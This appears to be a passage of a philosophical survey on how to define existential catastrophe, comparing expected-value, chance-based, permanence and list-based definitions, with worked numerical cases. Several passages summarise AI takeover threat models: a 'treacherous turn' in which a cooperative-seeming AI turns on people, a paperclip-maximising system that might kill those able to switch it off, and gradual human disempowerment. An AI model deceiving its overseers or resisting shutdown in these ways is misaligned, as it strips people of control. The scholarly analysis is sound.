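Some philosophers think it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and point out that people who do so end up richer. They could still accept imaging as part of a definition of catastrophe, because the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to choose. Someone can choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, while agreeing that evidence of a disaster is not itself a disaster.

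Imaging gives a less clear result for the takeover, because the result depends on how we describe it. Suppose that before the takeover, the future was worth about 50 units, and the evidence suggested that any such regime would have a 20% chance of being permanent. If we image on "a dictatorship takes power", expected value falls from 50 to 40, which is too small a drop to count as an existential catastrophe. If we image on "a dictatorship takes power with technology that makes it permanent", expected value falls to zero. The second gives the answer we want, but only someone who already knew the secret would have a reason to use it.

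### Chances in the world

Greaves's other way of dealing with the leak is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chance that the regime is permanent can be close to 100% even if nobody has any evidence of it. We can then go back to comparing expected value before and after, because we are no longer following anyone's beliefs. The basic formula stays the same, except that the two expected values now come from the objective chances at an earlier and a later time. (The formula in Greaves's working paper has the later time on the extinction term, but her verbal definition and her explanation of the symbols both use the earlier one. The earlier time makes more sense, because we want to compare the loss with what was at stake when the period began.)

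In the hidden lock-in case, the chances already reflect the regime's technology. Expected value falls from about 50 units to almost 0 at the takeover, however we describe it, and the leak changes nothing. Most people would give this answer.

The probabilities can't be those of fundamental physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact state of the world at any time fixes everything that happens later. The actual future then has a probability of 1 at every moment, so expected value never changes and nothing counts as an existential catastrophe.

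Some philosophers think these are the only real chances, but Greaves disagrees. A fair coin has, in a legitimate sense, a 50% chance of landing heads, even if someone who knew the position of every atom could predict the result. In the same way, our theories of politics may imply that there was a real chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put that chance at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves calls such chances macrotheoretical, meaning they belong to theories of the large-scale world.

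But there are many such theories. Biology, psychology and the social sciences all describe the world on a larger scale than physics does, and they may give the same event different chances. Suppose one political theory groups the new regime with earlier dictatorships, all of which fell, and gives it a good chance of falling too. Another theory also includes the regime's AI technology and gives it almost no chance of falling. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe according to the second theory but not the first. Greaves thinks that one level of description might turn out to be the right one for this purpose, or that we might say "existential catastrophe relative to this level", but either proposal would need more work.

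Natural disasters make the choice of level harder. Suppose a comet that nobody could ever deflect has been heading for the Earth since before there were humans. At a level that includes the orbits of comets, the chance of the collision has been close to 100% throughout human history. Expected value was therefore low all along and hardly falls when the comet hits, so humanity dies out without ever suffering an existential catastrophe. We could choose a coarser level, at which comets strike at random every so many million years. But a level coarse enough to leave out the comet's orbit might also leave out the regime's technology, and we need to include that technology to date the takeover correctly.

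Evidential probabilities give the right result for this comet if we use the evidence from before anyone saw it. A collision seemed very unlikely then, so imaging on the collision lowers expected value from nearly 100 units to 0.

### Catastrophes we already know about

Evidential probabilities have a different problem with past events. Greaves imagines that a permanent tyranny took over in 2010, that everyone has known this ever since, and that somebody asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change expected value, whether we use conditioning or imaging. The takeover therefore seems not to have been an existential catastrophe.

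Her direct reply is that the answer depends on the time. The takeover isn't an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence in 2023, but to decide whether it *was* one when it happened, we should use the evidence people had before it happened, or before it became certain to happen. People often talk about past disasters this way. But the definition is then incomplete until someone specifies a date as well as an observer. If astronomers announced the comet 50 years before it arrived, the collision would be an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence before the announcement, but not relative to the evidence on the day before the impact.

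She also points to the problem of old evidence, a similar puzzle in the philosophy of science. On a standard account, evidence supports a theory if learning it makes the theory more probable. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. They couldn't learn it again, but it clearly supported the theory. Greaves argues that this puzzle must have some solution, and that a similar one will probably work for past catastrophes, even if we don't yet know what it is. That is a reasonable expectation, but it means the definition relies on a solution that nobody has agreed on.

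The chance version avoids the problem, because the chances in 2009 and 2011 are the same whenever we ask about them.

### Which version to use

Greaves prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, though she doesn't think the case is conclusive. She thinks the chance version is too complicated to be useful because it requires choosing a level of description. She says that readers who mind this less, or who worry more about past catastrophes, could reasonably choose chances instead.

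Her preference makes most sense for people who still have a decision to make. Someone deciding how hard to resist a takeover can't look up the objective chance that it will last, and has to rely on the evidence. But a historian who later reads the regime's files wants to say that everything was lost on the day of the takeover, although nobody outside the inner circle could have known it. With Greaves's version, she can say this only by describing the takeover as a permanent one from the start, whereas the chance version lets her say it directly if she can defend her choice of level.

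## Must an existential catastrophe be sudden?

If people gradually handed over the economy and the government to AI systems, humanity could lose most of its future without anything happening that looked like a catastrophe at the time. Such a loss might have no start date, unlike a permanent dictatorship, which historians could date to the day it took power.

### The ordinary notion of a catastrophe

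In everyday speech, a catastrophe is something like an earthquake or a shipwreck. Convergence Analysis describes a catastrophe in this everyday sense as an event that happens over a fairly short time, has a fairly clear start and end, and causes destruction that people notice as it happens. The standard examples of existential catastrophe fit this description, such as a nuclear war or a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system that seemed cooperative turns against people. The descent into extinction or permanent collapse might take years, but it would have started with a clear-cut disaster.

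Ord builds part of this idea into his account. In a passage quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events whose total effect is bad, and says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where we failed. Greaves also begins by calling an existential catastrophe a type of possible event.

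There are practical reasons to require that an existential catastrophe be sudden. A forecast of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 makes sense only if the catastrophe would have at least a rough date. An event is also easier to prepare for than a trend, and responsibility for it is easier to assign. Without some such limit, the term could cover any long decline.

The standard examples of existential catastrophe can't show that suddenness is essential. In the LessWrong discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, a commenter noted that many of them, such as a comet strike, destroy both the long-term future and a great deal of observable value in the short term. Because the two losses occur together, we can't tell from these examples which one makes the event an existential catastrophe. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys split about equally on whether extinction would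 be sudden, so ordinary opinion doesn't settle the question either.

### Losing the future slowly

The study of existential risk has included slow losses from the start. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* used "bangs" for relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction, and "whimpers" for futures in which an advanced civilisation drifts "gradually but irrevocably" away from nearly everything we value. Bostrom therefore used speed to classify existential risks but didn't require them to be sudden.

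One of the slow catastrophes Bostrom calls "whimpers" is a race to settle space. Settlers who spend all their resources on sending out more settlers spread faster than those who stop to enjoy what they have, and eventually take over everything. Bostrom thought such a race could be difficult or impossible to stop once it began, so choices made fairly soon might decide an outcome in the very distant future.

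He also listed conquest by aliens as a whimper, because a civilisation spread across galaxies would take a long time to destroy. Whether a catastrophe is sudden therefore depends on the timescale used. A thousand-year decline is very slow for the people living through it, but it takes up only a millionth of a billion-year future.

Convergence Analysis argues that potential can be lost slowly, or without anyone noticing, and that the term "existential catastrophe" should cover both cases. The post relies partly on Ord's treatment of climate change. His main worry there is that what we do now could all but guarantee a later disaster, not that humanity will die out this century. In that case, this century could still be "the time when humanity's potential is destroyed". His risk estimates for the next hundred years include delayed catastrophes if the point of no return comes within that period.

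Ord's comparison with parents who don't educate their child makes a similar point, but it could describe two different situations. The parents might decide on a particular day that she will never go to school, though the effects of that decision would be slow. Or they might never decide this, but mean to send her and keep putting it off, so that each year does a little damage that she could still make up. Ord's example of humanity irrevocably giving up further technological progress is closer to the first situation.

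### Four meanings of "sudden"

Calling a catastrophe sudden can mean that its outcome becomes fixed quickly, that the harm arrives quickly, that people notice it happening, or that it consists of a single event. These often go together, but they don't have to:

| | Asteroid strike | Delayed climate damage | Gradual loss of human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast does the outcome become fixed? | At the last chance to deflect it | Possibly within decades | Over a long period, perhaps with no clear point |
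| How fast does the harm arrive? | Within hours to years | Over centuries | Slowly, and life may improve at first |
| Does anyone notice? | Yes, at the latest on impact | People see the damage but may miss the point of no return | Perhaps not |
| Is there a single event? | Yes | Not a single act, though there may be a threshold | No |

Even when an asteroid impact causes sudden harm, the outcome could have been fixed long before without anyone noticing. *Existential Risks* suggests that people who spotted an asteroid early enough would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear explosion. If nobody is watching, the last chance to do this could pass years before the impact.

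The distinction also explains how Ord can ask for a single decisive event and still include climate change. His decisive moment is when we fail, and the damage can come much later. That moment need not be cataclysmic, though Kasirzadeh reads his remark as support for the view that existential catastrophes are sudden, cataclysmic events. Climate change does strain the idea of a single event, because no one emission is the catastrophe, even if one happens to cross the threshold. As Ord says in another passage she quotes, climate change adds up the small effects of everyone's choices.

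People can also notice an event without noticing that it is bad. Ord's "desired dystopias" include worlds where we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that can't feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. The replacement could be quick and public, and people might celebrate it.

A gradual loss of control is the hardest case for the ordinary notion, because it may not be sudden in any of the four senses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a failure of this kind, in which "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. He doesn't call this an existential catastrophe, but Convergence Analysis thinks it would be one.

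### The slow decline case

Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units, extinction is worth 0, and the future loses 10% of its remaining value in each of 30 steps. It is worth 90 units after the first step and 81 after the second. After all 30 steps it is worth

100 × 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4.2.

About 96% of the value is gone. A war that destroyed that much in an afternoon would be an existential catastrophe whether we set α at 50% or 90%. But no single step destroys more than 10% of the value that remained when it began, so none of them qualifies.

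Greaves's chance-based definition compares expected value at two times, so it can add several steps together. The result depends on which times we choose:

| Period | Value at the start | Value at the end | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Steps 1 to 6 | 100 | 53.1 | 47% |
| Steps 1 to 7 | 100 | 47.8 | 52% |
| Steps 24 to 30 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 52% |
| Steps 1 to 30 | 100 | 4.2 | 96% |

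If α is 50%, an existential catastrophe occurs in every run of seven or more consecutive steps, and in no shorter run. There are 300 such runs, many of them overlapping, and it would be very odd to say that humanity had suffered 300 existential catastrophes. Raising α to 90% only changes the minimum from seven steps to 22, so the problem remains.

An ordinary takeover doesn't cause this problem. If we compare the start and end of the century in which it happened, then of the year, then of the day, we find the same large loss each time, so we can identify the event responsible. In the slow decline case, the loss becomes too small to count as a catastrophe as we shorten the period, so we never find such an event.

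This matters for forecasts too. Suppose each step takes 20 years, so that the whole decline takes six centuries. Each century then contains five steps, which together remove about 41% of the value left at its start. Someone who asks at the end of each century whether an existential catastrophe has occurred in the past hundred years will get the answer "no" six times, even though almost all the value is gone by the end of the sixth.

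Longer periods would catch this decline, but also much gentler ones. A loss of only 0.1% a year adds up to half the value after about 700 years. Choosing a standard length for the period means choosing how fast a decline must be to count, and we can't derive that speed from the idea of lost value.

Greaves prefers a version based instead on how far expected value falls if we suppose that a particular event happens. The fall may be 10% if the event is one step, but it is 96% if the event is the whole series, so the verdict depends on whether 30 steps can make up one event. Greaves gives the industrial revolution as a plausible example of an existential eucatastrophe, and it took many decades, so she apparently doesn't think events have to be brief. But historians had reasons to treat the industrial revolution as a unit, such as the way one invention led to another. There would be less reason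 to treat 30 unrelated misfortunes as one event.

Expected value already accounts for any decline people can foresee. If everyone knew that all 30 losses were coming, the future would be worth about 4 units from the start, and there would be hardly anything left to lose. The case works only if things had a real chance of going better at every step.

For example, suppose each generation has a 10% chance of passing a reform that would raise the remaining value by 90%, and that the value falls by 10% if it doesn't. Starting from 100 units, the average result is

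0.1 × 190 + 0.9 × 90 = 100,

so the initial estimate was fair. The chance that 30 generations in a row fail to pass the reform is about 4%. If they do all fail, expected value really has fallen from 100 units to 4.2, and each step was just another generation in which the reform didn't happen.

If the first step had made all the others nearly certain, most of the expected value would have been lost at once. That would be more like Ord's climate case, where the outcome is fixed early and the harm arrives later. So harm can arrive slowly even when expected value drops suddenly, and a definition that covers such cases might still not cover a slow decline in expected value.

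### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction for AI. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system acquires computers, factories and energy, and might kill the people who could switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing is strong enough to stop the system.

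On her accumulative hypothesis, AI instead causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which nobody can recover. She describes connected systems, chiefly the economy, politics and the military, in which a local failure spreads from one system to others, combines with further failures and makes them worse. For instance, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

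Her main scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

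To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing anything like extinction, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could become global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Survivors of a worldwide blackout would still have libraries, farmland and engineers, so her scenario also needs a reason why they couldn't rebuild.

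She also considers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is realistic and gives regulators a reason to watch for critical thresholds and early warning signs. But she says such monitoring needs significant development, and she calls for simulations to test the hypothesis, so for now the model is mainly useful for identifying what to look for.

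The scenario's most important feature for this question is its sudden end. The weakening takes over a decade, but the collapse begins with an attack that everyone notices. A defender of the ordinary notion could therefore accept the whole story and say that the collapse is the catastrophe and everything before it only made it more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts Ord's idea of a risk factor, which raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or makes us less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push countries to develop or use worse weapons.

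The expected-value definition doesn't always agree with this description. Suppose the future is worth 100 units without an unrecoverable collapse and 0 with one. If the years of weakening raise the chance of such a collapse from 5% to 60%, expected value falls from 95 units to 40, a loss of 58%. With α at 50%, an existential catastrophe has then occurred before the collapse itself. If the chance rises only to 30%, expected value falls by about 26%, and the weakening is just a risk factor. Whether the weakening counts as a catastrophe depends on how fragile society became, which people in 2040 may be unable to measure.

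### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that needs no final shock. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. For example, a government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content, even if it doesn't care about them.

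As AI does more of the work and the thinking, this second source of influence weakens. A company that no longer employs people loses little by ignoring what workers want, and a state that gets its revenue from automated industry has less need to please its citizens. Losses in one area worsen losses in another, because economic power shapes political decisions and culture, which in turn shape the economy. A firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose their influence as a result, which they call an existential catastrophe.

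Disempowerment can be relative, where people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The relative form is much harder to recognise as a disaster because each step may be popular and average incomes might rise throughout.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes gradual disempowerment to institutions attending to conspicuous problems and neglecting important ones. Once AI systems allocate resources quickly on this basis, human deliberation seems too slow, so institutions remove it. The disempowerment becomes irreversible when people can no longer contest decisions. If that happened at a particular time, even gradual disempowerment would have a point of no return, though people might recognise it only when they tried to object.

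*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in how people use AI, such as when a conversation leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests a link. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from those values. This suggests what one small step towards structural disempowerment might look like, though no one would call that step a catastrophe.

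The main objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, and that the public only looks on. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to present-day opposition to AI, including strikes by writers. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, so he thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. The expectation of very powerful AI might itself provoke an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

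This is a serious objection to how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but history gives it mixed support. Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that some futures could still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism also suggests a reply to the objection. Strikes and revolts have worked partly because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers, and AI would weaken that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when people are still needed but the danger is less obvious.

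The objection is about how likely a gradual loss is, but a definition still has to settle whether such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe if it happened.

### Should a definition require suddenness?

One response is to drop the requirement that an existential catastrophe be sudden. This fits the reason for caring about such catastrophes, since losing a future over two centuries is about as bad as losing the same future in a week. *The Veto Variable* (2026) supports this view by arguing that a single AI system with no harmful goal could leave people with authority in name only, the same outcome that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to competition among many systems. It concludes that "the terminal state, not any particular route, is the proper object of concern".

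The drawback is that existential catastrophes may no longer have dates. This might be tolerable, since historians disagree about when the western Roman Empire fell but few deny that it did. It is harder to accept that whether a catastrophe happened can depend on the period we pick, as it does in the slow decline case.

Requiring suddenness avoids that problem but can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a violent AI takeover from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of permanent gradual disempowerment from 10% to 30%. Both outcomes are worth 0, they can't both happen, and any other future is worth 100. If only sudden losses count, the policy halves existential risk, so anyone following Bostrom's maxipok rule would choose it, even though it lowers expected value from 80 to 65.

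A weaker requirement is that the outcome should become fixed fairly quickly, even if the harm comes later or nobody notices. This is close to Ord's decisive moment. It includes delayed climate damage and the parents who decide against school, but not the slow decline case. Whether it includes gradual disempowerment depends on whether there is a time after which people can't regain control.

The remaining option is to separate two kinds of existential loss by suddenness, much as Bostrom separated bangs from whimpers. This seems more useful than the other responses because the two kinds call for different precautions even when they are equally bad. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight and emergency planning for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data for accumulative ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI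 Risks* (Chin, 2025) also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and includes the sudden kind because leading AI companies already test for the capabilities behind it. The gradual kind has no single agent or defining event, so a test of one model could easily miss it.

The separation would also help forecasters, who could estimate the probability of each kind and add the two for a total. They would have to say which sense of "sudden" they meant, because delayed climate damage could belong to either group. They would also need a rule for mixed cases. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, over a decade of slow weakening is followed by a collapse that starts with a single attack. A forecaster who included it in both groups would count the same lost future twice.

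## Which combined definitions are on offer, and how do they handle the hard cases?

A loss of expected value can be enormous but temporary, and it can build up so slowly that no single event causes it. Several writers have tried to fix problems like these by adding a condition to the expected-value definition or by replacing it with one that handles the hard cases better.

### Adding permanence

Greaves prefers a combined definition, in which an existential catastrophe causes the "permanent loss" of much of the expected value of humanity's future. The case for adding "permanent" comes from an example in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. The victims have no descendants, and they outnumber everyone we can expect to live after 2200. The sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes on as normal.

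Suppose the normal future is worth 100 units and the torture −100. The whole future is then worth 0, the same as if humanity had died out at once. Under the plain expected-value definition, the torture is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. Greaves suggests that we might want to exclude it because in the cases people worry about, welfare stays low for the rest of humanity's existence, whereas here it plunges for a century and then recovers.

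The word "permanent" doesn't by itself exclude the torture case. Nothing can undo what the victims suffered, so it will always be true that the sadist destroyed most of the value of the future that began in the 2020s. Greaves deals with this in a footnote by counting a loss as permanent only if, for every later time, a large fraction of the value from that time onward is missing. In the torture case, the future from 2200 onward is still worth 100 units, so the loss isn't permanent.

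But the torture is by assumption as bad as extinction, so we have equally strong reasons to prevent either. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, someone following Bostrom's maxipok rule would prevent a 1% chance of extinction rather than a 10% chance of the torture. Ordinary speakers would also readily call the torture a catastrophe. Excluding it is reasonable only because nobody expects anything like it to happen.

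### Permanence as a probability

Some writers take permanence literally. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies the ways people could lose control of AI, and reserves its most severe category for existential catastrophe, meaning harm from which no future action would let society recover. The escape case, in which a worldwide dictatorship has a 1% chance of ever falling, doesn't qualify, because a revolt might work. Even the report's own example of an existential catastrophe, a nuclear winter followed by a "prolonged agricultural collapse", qualifies only if the survivors could never farm again.

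If we instead waited to see whether the loss ends, and the regime happened to fall after two centuries, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord found the same odd result in Bostrom's definition. This result also conflicts with Greaves's account, in which an unlikely escape is a eucatastrophe that reverses an earlier catastrophe.

Her footnote suggests a better reading if we use the probabilities at the time of the takeover. However late a date we pick, the regime has at most a 1% chance of having fallen by then, so expected value from that date onward is about 99% lower than it would have been. A later escape doesn't change this result, because the probabilities are those the evidence supported when the regime took power. "Permanent" then means very unlikely to end, which is similar to Forethought's definition of lock-in.

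This standard is demanding because a billion years contains 10 million centuries. A regime with only a 1% chance of falling in that time must have an average chance of about one in a billion per century. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century would look stable to anyone living under it, but it would probably be gone within about 7,000 years. A long period of stability is therefore weak evidence of permanence. We would also need a reason to think the usual causes of collapse no longer apply.

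Using probabilities doesn't help with a very long dystopia that is certain to end. Suppose humanity has a billion years left, worth 100 units spread evenly over time. The first 950 million years are a dystopia worth nothing, and people live well for the last 50 million. The dystopia destroys 95 of the 100 units. But no value is missing after it ends, so the loss isn't permanent by the footnote's test, just as it isn't for torture that is over by 2200.

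The obvious repair is to require that the loss last for most of humanity's remaining time. Bostrom had something similar in 2013, when he described existential risks as "pan-generational", meaning that they affect all or almost all future generations. However, the result depends on how we measure the loss:

| Counting from | Value without the dystopia | Value with it | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
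| The start | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Year 500 million | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Year 900 million | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Year 950 million | 5 | 5 | 0% |

With α at 50%, the loss is large enough at every date in the first 900 million years, which is clearly most of the time. With α at 90%, it is large enough only in the first 500 million, so the dystopia narrowly fails to qualify. The loss stops being large enough because the good years at the end make up more of the remaining value as they get closer. Counting the years in which people are much worse off than they would have been is simpler, and gives 95% whatever α is.

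"Worse off" has to include more than visible misery. One of Bostrom's categories is recurrent collapse, a never-ending cycle in which civilisation falls and recovers. No single collapse lasts, and people might live fairly well for half of each cycle, but humanity never gets past a certain level. The lasting loss is the gap between this future and the one humanity could have had. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) suggests that even a full recovery might leave such a gap, because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, which might greatly reduce the chance that the next one flourishes.

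### A fall of one standard deviation

Zach Stein-Perlman's suggestion in Linch's forum discussion, a fall in expected value of at least one standard deviation, avoids choosing a fraction at all. But it excludes extinction whenever a good future has less than an even chance, and in a safe world it fails in the opposite direction. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units and anything else is worth 0:

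| Chance of the good future | Expected value | Standard deviation | Smallest loss that counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 300% of expected value |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 90% | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.99 | 1.0 | 1% |

Under a threshold set in standard deviations, an event that lowers the expected value of humanity's future by 1% is an existential catastrophe if a good future was almost certain. If a good future was unlikely, an event counts only if it makes the future far worse than extinction. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the future was before the event, so it indicates how unusual a change is rather than how harmful it is.

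### A floor for splendid futures

In the same discussion, William Kiely proposed an absolute threshold: an outcome isn't an existential catastrophe if the world can still achieve more than 10<sup>30</sup> units of value, or roughly that many very happy years of life. He imagined an AI that achieves far less than 1% of the value possible with the universe's resources, but still fills the universe with "amazing conscious minds". If that future meets the threshold, it isn't an existential catastrophe under his proposal, even though it falls far short of the best possible one.

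A large civilisation could easily reach this floor. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life, or 10<sup>54</sup> years for minds that run on computers. If each year is worth one unit, humanity could waste 99.99% of the biological total and still reach the floor.

The floor is much harder for small futures to reach. A happy Earth with a hundred billion people for a billion years would be worth only about 10<sup>20</sup> units. Kiely might accept this, since he lists never leaving the solar system among the disappointing futures that an existential catastrophe can produce. But he wanted to avoid reporting an existential catastrophe before "all the good stuff" has happened, and that surely includes a billion years of happiness.

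Lowering the floor to 10<sup>20</sup> would put the happy Earth above it, but it would also let more dreary futures clear it. Kiely's original floor already lets some through. A tyranny that spread across the universe and gave people lives barely worth living, at a thousandth of a unit per year, would produce 10<sup>31</sup> units over 10<sup>34</sup> years of life, which is above that floor. A floor on the total can't separate a splendid future from a huge and dreary one, because a total can be large either because lives are good or because there are so many of them.

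The floor also doesn't account for how likely the world is to reach it. In the escape case, the catastrophe happens under this definition only when the regime kills the last people who could have overthrown it. Those killings destroyed 1% of the original expected value, but the earlier event that destroyed 99% doesn't count as the catastrophe.

### How much is a splendid future worth?

Another option is to count only very large losses of value as existential catastrophes. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value, and treats the quality of the futures in which we survive separately. *Against Maxipok* similarly describes a catastrophe that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". These definitions don't seem to count a world of a hundred billion free and happy people, like the common-sense utopia, as a catastrophe.

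Whether they do depends on how good the alternatives were. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that a future in which flourishing civilisations filled a whole galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as one that never left the solar system. If the best future is a billion times as good as the utopia, the utopia is practically indistinguishable from extinction on that scale.

A future can also fall short without being small. Forethought lists ways in which even a rich and free society might go badly wrong, such as by treating conscious digital beings as property or by misunderstanding what makes a life go well. It suggests thinking of a future's value as the product of many such factors. If there are ten, and a society scores 80% on each, its value is

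0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11,

or 11% of the best. Locking in this society when the best was otherwise certain would destroy 89% of expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not at 90%. In Linch's discussion, Michael Aird doubted that people's estimates would change much if they required a loss of 99% of potential instead of 75%. This example shows when they would: if many plausible futures are good but flawed, a great deal of probability could lie between those two thresholds.

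Forethought defines these comparisons using gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. If someone thinks a guaranteed utopia is better than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction, then for her the utopia is worth at least 60% of the best future. Locking it in therefore loses at most 40% of the value, which isn't an existential catastrophe when α is 50%. She doesn't need to add a floor to the definition to get this result.

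If someone would accept the gamble and risk extinction for a future better than the utopia, they can't easily object to a definition that treats the loss of that better future as enormous.

But if she prefers the utopia to any gamble with a substantial risk of extinction, however good the prize, her scale needs an upper limit on value. Forethought argues that this limit is a problem because there is no matching limit on how bad things can get. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, and someone could in principle fill them all with suffering. If the utopia is already close to the upper limit, even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of this could make the expected value of human survival negative. Extinction would then be an improvement in expected value, so the expected-value definition couldn't use it as the measure of a terrible loss.

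### A list of endpoints

All these definitions require someone to measure the value of the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, instead defines existential catastrophe as at least one of three permanent outcomes. The first is human extinction, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and have no realistic way to get it back.

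A list makes forecasts much easier to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of extinction, a 7% chance that humanity permanently loses its capacity for civilisation, and a 15% chance that it permanently loses its influence. Extinct people have neither capacity nor influence, so the 5% is part of both the other figures. If nothing else overlaps, the total is

5% + 2% + 10% = 17%,

rather than the 27% we would get by adding the original numbers. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome would also be wrong, because it treats them as independent. That would give a total risk of about 25%.

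The list also handles gradual losses well. It includes disempowerment through many small acts of delegation as long as the result is permanent, so nobody has to identify a single event that caused it.

But a list-based definition covers only the outcomes on the list. The brief torture case doesn't qualify, because afterwards humanity is alive, capable and in charge. Neither does a free and prosperous civilisation that keeps trillions of digital minds in misery forever. Bostrom's 2013 list covered this second case under "flawed realisation". It also included "subsequent ruination", in which a good start later goes permanently wrong. However, both categories again depended on value judgements.

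A list can also include outcomes that aren't terrible. Bostrom counts all cases of premature extinction, though he accepts that some might be relatively benign on some theories of value. The 2026 paper assumes that the end of *Homo sapiens* would also end humanity's prospects, but says that anyone who thinks successors could preserve them would have to revise the classification.

The list also requires some value judgements, because people have to decide what makes a civilisation "viable" and which kinds of influence are "meaningful". The paper acknowledges that deciding when disempowerment is existential involves judgements about whose interests matter, and its definition of irreversible collapse still refers to humanity's long-term potential.

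Finally, the endpoints on the list are outcomes, so the list has the same uncertainty as the after-the-fact definition. In the escape case, people living under the regime couldn't be sure their disempowerment was permanent.

### What descriptive conditions cost

Greaves sees a general trade-off in adding descriptive language to an evaluative definition, or substituting it for evaluative language, to pick out the cases one thinks most important. The definition becomes more informative, but also more complicated and narrower. Requiring permanence is a small step in this direction, and listing endpoints goes much further.

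One of her examples requires the catastrophe to have a particular source, such as badly managed new technology. This might suit a government office that regulates technology, since everything in the category would be its responsibility. But the same definition would be useless to a space agency, because it would exclude an asteroid impact that killed everyone.

Descriptive conditions also depend on the beliefs of whoever chooses them. Greaves loses little by requiring permanence because she thinks short bursts of astronomical suffering are unrealistic. If someone expected companies to run vast numbers of suffering digital minds for a few decades and then switch them off, her definition would exclude what they feared most. A descriptive list at least shows readers which outcomes count, but the choice of outcomes still depends on somebody's values.

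### A two-part definition

None of these proposals deals with the fact that a slow loss can be as bad as a sudden one and yet not look like a catastrophe. The following definition isn't a published proposal. It is a construction for testing whether the useful parts of the others fit together, and it uses two terms:

- An **existential loss** is a fall of more than half in the expected value of humanity's future, compared with immediate extinction, that will probably last for most of the time humanity would otherwise have had.
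- An **existential catastrophe** is an existential loss in which expected value falls by more than half within ten years.

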